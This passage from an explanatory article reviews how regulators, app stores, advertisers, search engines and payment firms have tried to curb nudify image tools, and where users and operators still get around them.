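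This is more than the EU ban has achieved so far, and it shows that a determined local authority can reach some foreign operators. But a site that blocks only Californians can still serve everyone else, and anyone in California can get around the block with a VPN. The Institute found 181 sites the following winter, so customers who lost a site evidently had alternatives, as did customers of attack sellers that were shut down.

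The settlement is also small compared with what a large site can earn. Its main value may have been the order to stop, which a court can enforce with heavier penalties if the company returns under the same ownership, though such an order is of little use against an anonymous operator.

Virginia and Oregon have sued a very different kind of defendant, Elon Musk's companies. The states do not need to search for the owner, and the companies have assets that a court could seize. But the companies can also afford a long legal fight, and Grok has many lawful uses that a court would have to protect. Neither state filed until November, so the effect of the lawsuits on Grok's safeguards is still unknown.

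### What the app store searches found

App stores have produced one of the clearer changes. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched Apple's and Google's stores for common terms from nudify advertising and readily found nudify apps. When it repeated the searches in June, the apps no longer appeared. The Institute concluded that both companies had acted.

Bad publicity is a more likely cause of this than the new rules. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, and others had already published lists of nudify apps in the two stores. The EU ban was still six months away, and Apple reportedly added an explicit rule against nudify apps only in the autumn, so both came too late to be the cause.

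An empty search does not prove that the apps are gone. A store can hide an app from certain search terms without deleting it, and a developer can bring a deleted app back as a "clothes changer". A search for nudify terms would probably have missed the unsafe face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues found, because none of those apps advertised nudification.

A rule against apps marketed for undressing people would also miss these apps. To enforce a rule based on what an app can do, stores would have to test each app and retest it after updates. Google already had such a rule for generative AI when Daffalla and colleagues tested the apps, yet most of the Android ones allowed every swap. A written rule evidently achieves little unless the store checks that apps follow it.

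Providers can also avoid the app stores' rules by running nudify bots inside Telegram, where the bots need no listing of their own. Removing Telegram from the stores would affect a huge number of people who use it for ordinary messages. The stores could instead require Telegram to remove such bots to stay listed, which would be hard for the company to ignore.

Removing apps may still prevent a good deal of misuse. The Commission believes that app stores are often the main way people reach these tools, and people browsing a store may be more casual than those who go straight to a nudify site. But the Institute's searches measured only what people could find. A fall in downloads would be better evidence that removals reduce misuse, especially if visits to nudify websites did not rise.

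### Routes that remain open

Websites are the most obvious alternative to a banned app. Advertising still leads people to them, despite Meta's promise to act against it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 600 identical advertisements for nudify tools that ran on Facebook and Instagram in Britain between April and July 2025. Well over a year later, Mantzarlis found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten leading sites.

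Search engines can also keep listing a site after it has closed. In the audit of European politicians, searches for 26 of them still returned records from websites that no longer existed, some of which authorities had seized. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines automatically drop every result for a seized address. This would cost search engines little and harm few lawful publishers, since a court or an authority has already judged the site. The researchers also want hosts, payment providers and app stores to have a legal duty to check their customers, backed by a British type of liability under which a company can be guilty of failing to prevent a crime.

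Such duties could cover the firms that turn card payments into cryptocurrency for nudify sites, but not payments from a customer's private wallet.

Of the measures described here, only criminal law applies to people who run models on their own computers. Someone who has already downloaded an image model does not need an app store, a payment company or a website that authorities can block. Police may find the pictures on a seized computer or trace them after someone shares them, but by then the harm has usually happened. The EU ban can still discourage people from offering new modified models, if authorities treat those models as systems and can identify the uploaders.

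The ban's effect on the large websites should be easier to measure. The ten that Mantzarlis examined received more than 38 million visits in October, about a sixth of them (6.3 million) from the EU. If EU visits fall over the coming months while visits from other countries hold steady, the ban will be the most likely reason. Researchers would also have to look for new sites that replace the old ones, and for Europeans who disguise their location, since both could make the ban look more effective than it is.
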